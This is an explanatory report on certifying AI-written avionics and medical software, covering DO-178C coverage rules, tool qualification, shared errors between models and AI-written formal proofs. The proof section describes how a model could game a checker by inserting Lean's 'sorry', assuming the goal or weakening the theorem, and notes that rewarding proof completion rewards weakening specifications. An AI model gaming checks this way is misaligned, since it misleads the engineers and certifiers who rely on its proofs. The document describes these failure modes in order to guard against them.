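Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. At level A, for example, the engineer who wrote a function cannot also confirm that it meets its requirements.

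### From requirement to code to test

As an invented example, a landing gear warning must sound when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the gear is not locked down, or when the crew press a test button. Engineers break this requirement down into low-level requirements, which are precise enough to program from. A programmer writes the code, and a tester derives tests from the requirements. Records link each requirement to its code and its tests. An auditor can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that traces to no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

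The tests have to come from the requirements, not the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, quote the official reasoning for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. A tester who works from the code can't discover a requirement that the programmer forgot, and will tend to treat whatever the code does as the expected result.

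### Coverage of conditions

Once the tests exist, the maker measures how much of the code they exercise. For example, the code may have to evaluate `(a and b) or c`, where a means that the aircraft is below 500 feet, b that the landing gear is not locked down, and c that the crew are pressing the test button.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, which a single test with the warning sounding might do. Decision coverage requires one test in which the whole expression is true and one in which it is false, but the button need not be pressed in either test. Level A therefore adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough to show this here.

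| Test | a: below 500 feet | b: gear not locked | c: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Sounds |
| FTF | False | True | False | Silent |
| TFF | True | False | False | Silent |
| TFT | True | False | True | Sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in the height, so together they show that the height affects the result. TTF and TFF do the same for the gear, as do TFF and TFT for the button.

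Condition coverage of n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. For three conditions, the minimum is four tests, compared with eight for every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software in five airborne units from the 1990s included two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while condition coverage could need as few as 37 tests.

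Full coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes `a and (b or c)`, all four tests still give the expected results and achieve full condition coverage of the faulty code, but the test button works only below 500 feet. A tester who read the requirement would probably also press the button at cruising height, with the gear retracted (FTT), and find the mistake. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, so its usefulness depends on how good the requirements and tests are.

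### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is not excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

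No test programme can confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, the maker would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

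Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that the software will run for another t hours is

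R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An observer needs other evidence to be more optimistic.

DO-178C supplies that other evidence by regulating how software is developed. The maker shows that people reviewed the requirements, traced the code to them, tested it and resolved the problems they found. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software that meets level A.

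A method's past success is also limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion target requires. Critics of the earlier edition also objected that condition coverage was extremely expensive and that studies had not established its benefits. They preferred to require developers to present direct evidence that the particular system was safe.

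The best practical argument for the process is the very good safety record of airliners. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that past success counts as evidence only if the new product closely resembles the old ones. People wrote the software in those airliners, so their record is weaker evidence for the process when a language model writes the code.

### Qualifying the model as a tool

A maker can treat a code-writing model as a development tool and try to show that it is trustworthy enough for its output to need less checking. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to do this, which is called tool qualification. Tool qualification has five levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The levels below are from the FAA's guidance.

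| Use of the tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces airborne software and could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and its result justifies dropping other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A few conventional code generators have qualified at the top level. The generator in SCADE, a design package for safety-critical software, translates diagrams into C code. Every diagram has an exact meaning, so an engineer can determine whether the resulting code is correct.

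A request in English has no such exact meaning, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a language model should produce for every request. Code coverage would not help much either, because the program that runs a model consists mostly of repeated arithmetic. Testers could exercise every condition in it without learning whether the model's billions of parameters lead to correct code. EASA (2026) says in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that makers may find the behaviour of machine learning in general hard to describe fully through requirements.

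Variation between runs is another obstacle. DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, and hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero. A maker could run a fixed copy on its own computers and control the settings so that the output, including any errors, repeated exactly, but this would not make errors less frequent.

Updates may be the hardest problem. When a qualified tool changes, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects. If one module of a compiler changes, the analysis may show that most of the old evidence still applies. Retraining a model can alter all its parameters, so no part of the old evidence clearly still applies. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) predicts that code-writing models will need the strictest category of qualification, and will need it again for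 every new version. New models arrive every few months, so a supplier could easily withdraw a model before a manufacturer finishes qualifying it.

According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a tool's user bears full responsibility for qualifying it, and the qualification applies only to a specific application. Suppliers of conventional tools often help by selling a kit with the tool's requirements, error messages and test reports. The developer of a general-purpose model has little reason to prepare such a kit for a market as small as avionics.

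A model can still help without being qualified if nobody relies on its output. For example, a maker could have a model search the code for errors after engineers have completed all the required reviews. If the model misses an error, the maker is no worse off.

### Checking the code as if a person had written it

The alternative is to put the model's code through every check that a person's code would face. DO-178C already permits this, because a tool needs qualification only if the maker uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required step without verifying its output. EASA applies the same principle to AI tools. Those whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, while a tool that people rely on without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

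This approach avoids most of the difficulties with qualification. The maker certifies the code it already has, so it doesn't matter that the model may write something different later. Once an engineer has compiled that code, it is ordinary deterministic software, and the supplier can update or withdraw the model without affecting it.

Using a model to write the code saves a limited amount of work. Suppose programming takes 15% of the work on a level A project, and requirements, reviews, tests and records take the rest. A model that wrote all the code with no human effort would save at most 15%. If its code needed 10% more checking than a person's, and checking made up half the project, the saving would fall to 10%. The maker could save much more by having the model draft the requirements, tests and trace links as well, but that weakens the checks the approach depends on.

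### Defect rates in recent experiments

How much checking the code needs depends on how many defects it contains, and there is little public data on this for airborne software. The closest experiments are on automotive software. In 2025, Marc Pavel and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex on a vehicle programming task. They found frequent syntax errors, references to things that did not exist and misuse of real interfaces. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced a correct solution, and only when the prompt included both a standard list of vehicle signals and a skeleton of the code. Simpler prompts failed even after several rounds of correction. A compiler would catch many of these errors, so they would slow development but pose little danger.

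*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) compared code from five chatbots against MISRA C++, a set of rules that bans error-prone ways of writing C++ in critical systems. Developers can check compliance with many of these rules automatically. But code that follows all of them can still behave incorrectly, for example by sounding a warning at the wrong height.

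Studies of ordinary software give clearer error rates. In December 2025 the company CodeRabbit compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found an average of about 10.8 problems per change written with AI, against 6.5 per change written by people alone. CodeRabbit sells automatic code review, so it benefits from such findings, and the two groups of changes may have differed in difficulty. In 2025 the evaluation group METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers judged that none of the passing solutions was ready to use without changes. Inadequate tests were among the most common reasons, which matters in aviation because DO-178C treats tests as part of the product's evidence.

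These models are old, and current ones program far better, so the error rates are probably higher than a project starting today would see. The kind of error may matter more than the number. Dasu and colleagues found that models often write code that runs but does not do what its comments describe. A compiler accepts such code, so requirements-based tests and reviewers have to find the fault.

### One misunderstanding in the requirements, code and tests

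In the landing gear warning example, one model could draft the low-level requirements, the code and the tests. The original requirement refers to height above the ground, but the model could misinterpret this as altitude above sea level and write a low-level requirement for the warning to sound when the altimeter shows less than 500 feet. Its code would then compare the altimeter reading with 500, and its tests would use readings of 400 and 600.

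Every link from requirement to code to test is in place, all the tests pass and condition coverage is complete. But Denver's airport is more than 5,000 feet above sea level, so a crew that forgot to lower the landing gear there would get no warning.

People make this kind of mistake too. The flight control software involved in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes acted on a single sensor because its design called for that, so checking the code against the design would not have revealed the problem. Independence is meant to reduce this risk, since a second engineer may interpret "above the ground" correctly. The second reading may add little if the same model drafts everything.

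The likelihood of a shared error is more important here than the error rate itself. Imagine a project with 1,000 requirements, of which the author of the code misreads 1%. If the author of the tests makes the same mistake in 5% of those cases, the expected number of undetected errors is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

If the tests repeat the mistake in 60% of cases, the number rises to 6, although the code is no worse.

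Research on human programmers suggests that programs can share errors even when different people write them separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together on about one in two million inputs, but joint failures were far more common. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

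Language models also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The test used exam questions, not avionics requirements, so the figure does not transfer directly to the example above. But it is a good reason not to count a second model as an independent reviewer until someone has measured how often the two make the same mistakes.

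Models write worse tests when they can see the code. Dong Huang and colleagues gave 11 models correct and incorrect programs to test. On examples from real projects, the tests that models wrote for incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs than those they wrote for correct code. Like the human testers described in the DO-178B guidance, the models seem to assume that what the code does is what it should do. Adding a plain description of the program's purpose improved the tests.

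A maker can reduce these risks by having an engineer write the tests from the original requirement, without access to the model's low-level requirements or code. Planting faults in the code would show how many of them the tests catch, but it would not expose a misread requirement. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the low-level requirements with the original ones or run the software in a flight simulator with real terrain. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) explores formal checks for AI-written safety-critical code.

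The standard's definition of independence also has a gap because it concerns people. If one engineer asks a model for the code and a colleague asks the same model for the tests, then on record two different people did the work. An auditor who looked only at the signatures might accept this, though it would defeat the purpose of the rule. Aviation authorities could close the gap by stating whether work from the same model can ever count as independent.

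### What the aviation authorities have published

Most official documents on AI in aviation cover trained models that are part of the aircraft or help to operate it, such as a neural network that recognises runways in camera images. The network's behaviour depends on its training data, so the regulator needs evidence about that data and about the conditions in which the network works reliably. A landing gear warning program that a language model helped to write contains no trained model, so the regulator does not need such evidence for the finished program.

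EASA has gone furthest on AI in operation. It distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), those that cooperate with people and may act under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). In 2023 EASA was already applying its early guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual design. It published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will adapt it to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

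The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, and favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. G-34/WG-114, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE, issued a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. It then worked on a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

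DO-178C and DO-330 remain the relevant standards for AI that writes airborne software, and the FAA's guidance on them dates from 2017. EASA's statement about verified outputs is the clearest recent indication of how an authority would treat such tools, but it comes from a conference paper and is not a rule. The paper also does not define "independently" for cases where models both write and check the code.

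The reliability of AI output will soon matter for compliance records as well as code. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten AI systems from 50 entries for a competition at its September conference. One finalist, Xcert AI, helps engineers work through certification requirements. An invented sentence in a compliance record could hide a missing test, so engineers will have to check the records as carefully as the code.

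### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which also has graded levels, but in reverse order, with D the most demanding. It strongly recommends condition coverage at level D. For each tool, the carmaker assesses whether a fault in the tool could lead to a dangerous error in the car, and how likely the carmaker would be to notice. If later checks would very probably catch the error, the tool needs no qualification. A carmaker can therefore use a language model on much the same terms as an aircraft supplier, provided it has evidence that its checks work. That evidence is harder to produce if the same model also wrote the tests.

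IEC 62304 gives makers of medical software more freedom than the aviation standard gives makers of aviation software. It has no equivalent of aviation's five tool qualification levels and sets no required level of code coverage, even for class C software. The maker of an insulin pump could adopt condition coverage voluntarily, and has good reason to if a model writes the dosing code. If it doesn't, it will have to explain to a reviewer why the tests it chose are enough.

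## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

Each test covers one input, so even thousands of tests leave most of a program's possible inputs untried. Formal verification covers them all by proving mathematically that the program satisfies its specification, an exact written statement of what it should do. For decades, such proofs took so much expert time that few projects attempted them. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs during this work that had gone unnoticed for years.

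### Specification, proof and checker

Suppose a doctor's plan raises an insulin dose by two units at a time, but never above a maximum. The code below is in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs.

```lean
def nextDose (current maxDose : Nat) : Nat :=
  if current + 2 ≤ maxDose then current + 2 else maxDose

theorem never_exceeds (current maxDose : Nat) :
    nextDose current maxDose ≤ maxDose := by
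  unfold nextDose
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl maxDose
```

The first two lines are the program. The next two are the specification, which states that for any two whole numbers the next dose is at most the maximum. The rest is the proof, which considers two cases. If the current dose plus two is within the maximum, the program returns that sum, and the condition shows that it is small enough. Otherwise the program returns the maximum, and every number is at most itself. These four lines of proof cover every pair of numbers, whereas a hundred tests would cover only a hundred pairs.

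A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from fixed rules of logic, regardless of how convincing the proof looks. If a model ended the proof with an invented rule called `Nat.dose_le_max`, Lean would reject the proof because no such rule exists. Lean would also reject a proof that misapplied a real rule. The model would receive an error message and try again, so the hallucination would use some computing time but could not make a false theorem pass. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason.

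The maker still has to close a few loopholes. A model could fill a gap in a proof with Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, or add the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so a short automatic check catches both. A model could also replace the theorem with an easier one, so it should not be allowed to edit the specification.

### What Claude proved

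The 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding programs enormous numbers of generated inputs. For each library, programmers had already written short test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. A crash or memory error counts as a bug. Attackers can often use memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, to take control of a computer.

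Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of these tests into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program. Claude proved this property for 239 test programs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

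The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing cannot try them all. If a billion fuzzing inputs caused no crash, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 3 in a billion, but only for inputs generated in the same way, and an attacker looks for the rare inputs that do cause crashes. A proof does not require estimating which inputs users will supply, and making that estimate is the hardest part of testing a chatbot.

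The theorem does have conditions, and each one leaves something open.

| What the theorem covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The calls that the test program makes | Library functions that the test program never calls |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread | Faults that occur when several threads use the library at once |
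| Programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a model of Linux and a fixed memory budget | The same library compiled for other chips, such as those in most PCs and phones |

The second row matters most for medical products. An image library that turned every X-ray black without crashing would satisfy the theorem, as would a dose calculator that always gave ten times the right dose.

If Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched code, so users benefit only once they install the fix. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications that Claude could not prove. The 123 libraries are therefore the successes from a longer list, and their number is little help in estimating how often an attempt on a new library would succeed.

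The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion. Either total is far more than people could read, but they do not have to read the proofs because the kernel checks every line.

### Comparison with seL4

The usual benchmark for human effort in software verification is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 required 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

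The comparison with Anthropic's few weeks overstates the AI's advantage in two ways. First, Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, reported in 2009 that nearly half of the 20 person-years went into general tools and methods. They expected a similar kernel to need about six person-years of proof work. Second, they proved that the code does exactly what its specification describes, which is a much stronger property than the absence of crashes.

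A closer comparison is xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with the help of Claude Code. (Zeldovich is also an author of the Anthropic report.)

| | seL4 | xv6 | OSS-Fuzz libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 test programs from 123 libraries |
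| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | 180 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |
| Property | The code does exactly what its specification describes | The kernel never breaks its internal rules, and certain commands print only permitted output | The program exits without crashing |

If both MIT researchers worked full time for the 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year, not counting the computing. That includes building the method from scratch. In one respect, xv6 is harder to verify than seL4, because several processor cores run its code at the same time. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

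Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, helped design its intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. The agents did most of the work of writing the proof, but an expert still had to decide what to prove and how to divide it up.

### Benchmarks for verified code

Tests on small programs show how quickly proof writing has improved. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean generating code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs them spelled out. The problems also differ between languages, so the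 percentages are not directly comparable.

An English description of the task did not significantly improve the results. On an easier task, verifying existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 also test whether models can write the specification. VERINA has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for about 73% of tasks and a correct specification for about 52%, but completed only about 5% of the proofs. CLEVER has 161 problems. For each one, the model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, write a program, and prove that the program meets the specification. The best system completed all four steps for one problem.

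Those scores are now badly out of date as a measure of proof writing. A system that can verify a whole kernel could probably prove most of VERINA's short programs correct. The specification scores may have risen less, because a model gets an error message when its proof fails but may get none when its specification is poor.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The next two specifications in the table also fail. Each row shows a wrong answer that the specification would accept for the input 3, 1, 3.

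| Specification | Wrong output that it accepts |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| The output is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| The output is in order and contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

The insulin theorem at the start of this section has the same weakness. A program that always returned a dose of zero would never exceed the maximum.

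A specification can also be impossible to violate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. Every specially trained translation model tested on the benchmark made silent corrections of this kind.

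Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, collect several measurements of how often specifications go wrong:

- An agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its statements, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures refer to all the statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.
- Specifications that models wrote for Verus left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.
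- In SysMoBench, models had to describe existing software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems. They scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on whether the description matched the code. Asked to describe one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper on which the program was based.

The first of these concerns mathematics and the third concerns models of whole systems, so neither gives an error rate for, say, a dosing program. Runtime Verification also sells the expertise it recommends. But the results agree with VERINA's, and they have a plausible cause. A developer who rewards an agent for completing proofs also rewards it for weakening the theorem, much as giving a model points for guesses rewards it for guessing.

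People check specifications in several ways. The simplest is to give the specification some outputs known to be right and others known to be wrong, as in the sorting table. Another is to put an old bug back into the program and confirm that the proof fails. A third is to run the program to check that the theorem describes something that can happen. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a system that never responds would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds.

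Someone also has to read the specification, which is easier if it is short. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean's kernel checked the proof against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by weakening the specification. The part that people have to trust, which includes the specification and a model of the processor, came to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proof. Reading that much formal logic still takes an expert weeks. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*,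 2026).

Software can sometimes derive a specification from existing code. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated a textbook from Rocq into Lean. A program used the Rocq original to generate the correctness condition for each translation, so nobody had to write them by hand. This works well for translating or speeding up old code, but a new product has no original to compare with.

### Compiler, hardware and checker

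Even with a good specification, the proof depends on parts that nobody has proved correct. The original seL4 proof concerned C code, so it assumed that the compiler translated the code faithfully, but compilers have bugs too. The Anthropic, MIT and Google DeepMind projects avoid this assumption by proving facts about the compiled program that the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Working on compiled programs also lets one method cover code written in many programming languages.

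The proof then relies on a mathematical model of the processor and usually of the operating system. These models are large and can contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model while verifying xv6. A real chip can also differ from a correct model because of a design flaw, a manufacturing defect or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. A proof about software can't rule these out, so manufacturers still need to test the hardware and, in critical devices, include a backup.

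The checker is the last component that must be trusted. It is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and thousands of people use the same one, so a serious fault has a good chance of being found. However, a model that tries millions of proofs might trigger a fault that no person would. Keles notes that Lean users now discuss this possibility when a new AI-written proof appears, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

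Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This is good advice for certifiers. seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert earned their reputations through years of peer review and use, during which people still found bugs in them. A new proof by an AI may be just as valid, but fewer people will have examined its assumptions.

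### DO-333 and proofs in certification

Under DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, aviation authorities already accept proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, the method must never report that a property holds when it might not, and the maker must justify every assumption. The maker must also show that the property survives compilation, unless the proof is about the compiled program itself.

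Code coverage makes little sense for a proof, because no tests run. The maker must instead show that the requirements are complete, that the proof fully covers each of them, and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. Some tests on the aircraft's actual computer are still required, because a proof about a model of the hardware cannot show how the real hardware behaves. Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380 before the supplement existed.

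An AI-written proof would fit these rules better than AI-written code does. The maker would have to qualify the checker as a tool, but not the language model, because the checker verifies everything the model produces. At software level A, the checker would have to be qualified to TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on how much other work the proof replaces. This is realistic because a checker is a small deterministic program with an exact purpose.

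The supplement doesn't help with a misread requirement. If the specification for the landing gear warning used altitude above sea level, a model could prove the faulty program correct for every possible altimeter reading.

No manufacturer appears to have announced a certified aircraft system or medical device whose approval relied on AI-written proofs. The large projects date from autumn 2026, and certification often takes years, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence about whether an authority would accept such proofs.

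### Dosing rules and clinical judgments

UpDoc's dosing software is the kind of medical program that suits a proof, because a doctor's plan already states what it should do. Take the invented rule from the UpDoc example, which adds two units when the average of the last three morning readings is above 130. A maker might want to prove three things about it:

1. The new dose never exceeds the doctor's maximum.
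2. No single change is larger than 20% of the current dose.
3. The dose never rises if any of the three readings was below 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar.

The first property needs a cap like the one in the Lean program. The second is false for small doses, since adding two units to a dose of eight is an increase of 25%. The third is also false. Readings of 60, 170 and 170 average about 133, so the rule would raise the dose of a patient who had recently had dangerously low blood sugar. An attempt to prove the second or third property would fail and lead the maker to a case where it is false, which a modest set of tests might never include. The maker could then add the missing conditions and prove all three.

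Such a proof covers only what the calculator does with the numbers it receives, so the maker still has to test how often the language model records a spoken reading incorrectly.

Most clinical judgments have no equivalent of the three statements. A maker might want to prove that a chatbot sends everyone who needs emergency care to hospital, but no one can define "needs emergency care" for every message a person might type. Agreement with a panel of doctors is a sensible standard for a test but cannot serve as a specification, because the panel has judged only the messages it has seen. Keles makes a similar point about software in general by comparing it with a car, where the engine has exact requirements but the comfort of a seat depends on guidelines and taste.

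Many products contain both kinds of task. A model could easily prove that a program adds up a HAS-BLED score correctly. But one of the points is for a major bleed, and deciding whether a patient's notes describe one requires judgment.
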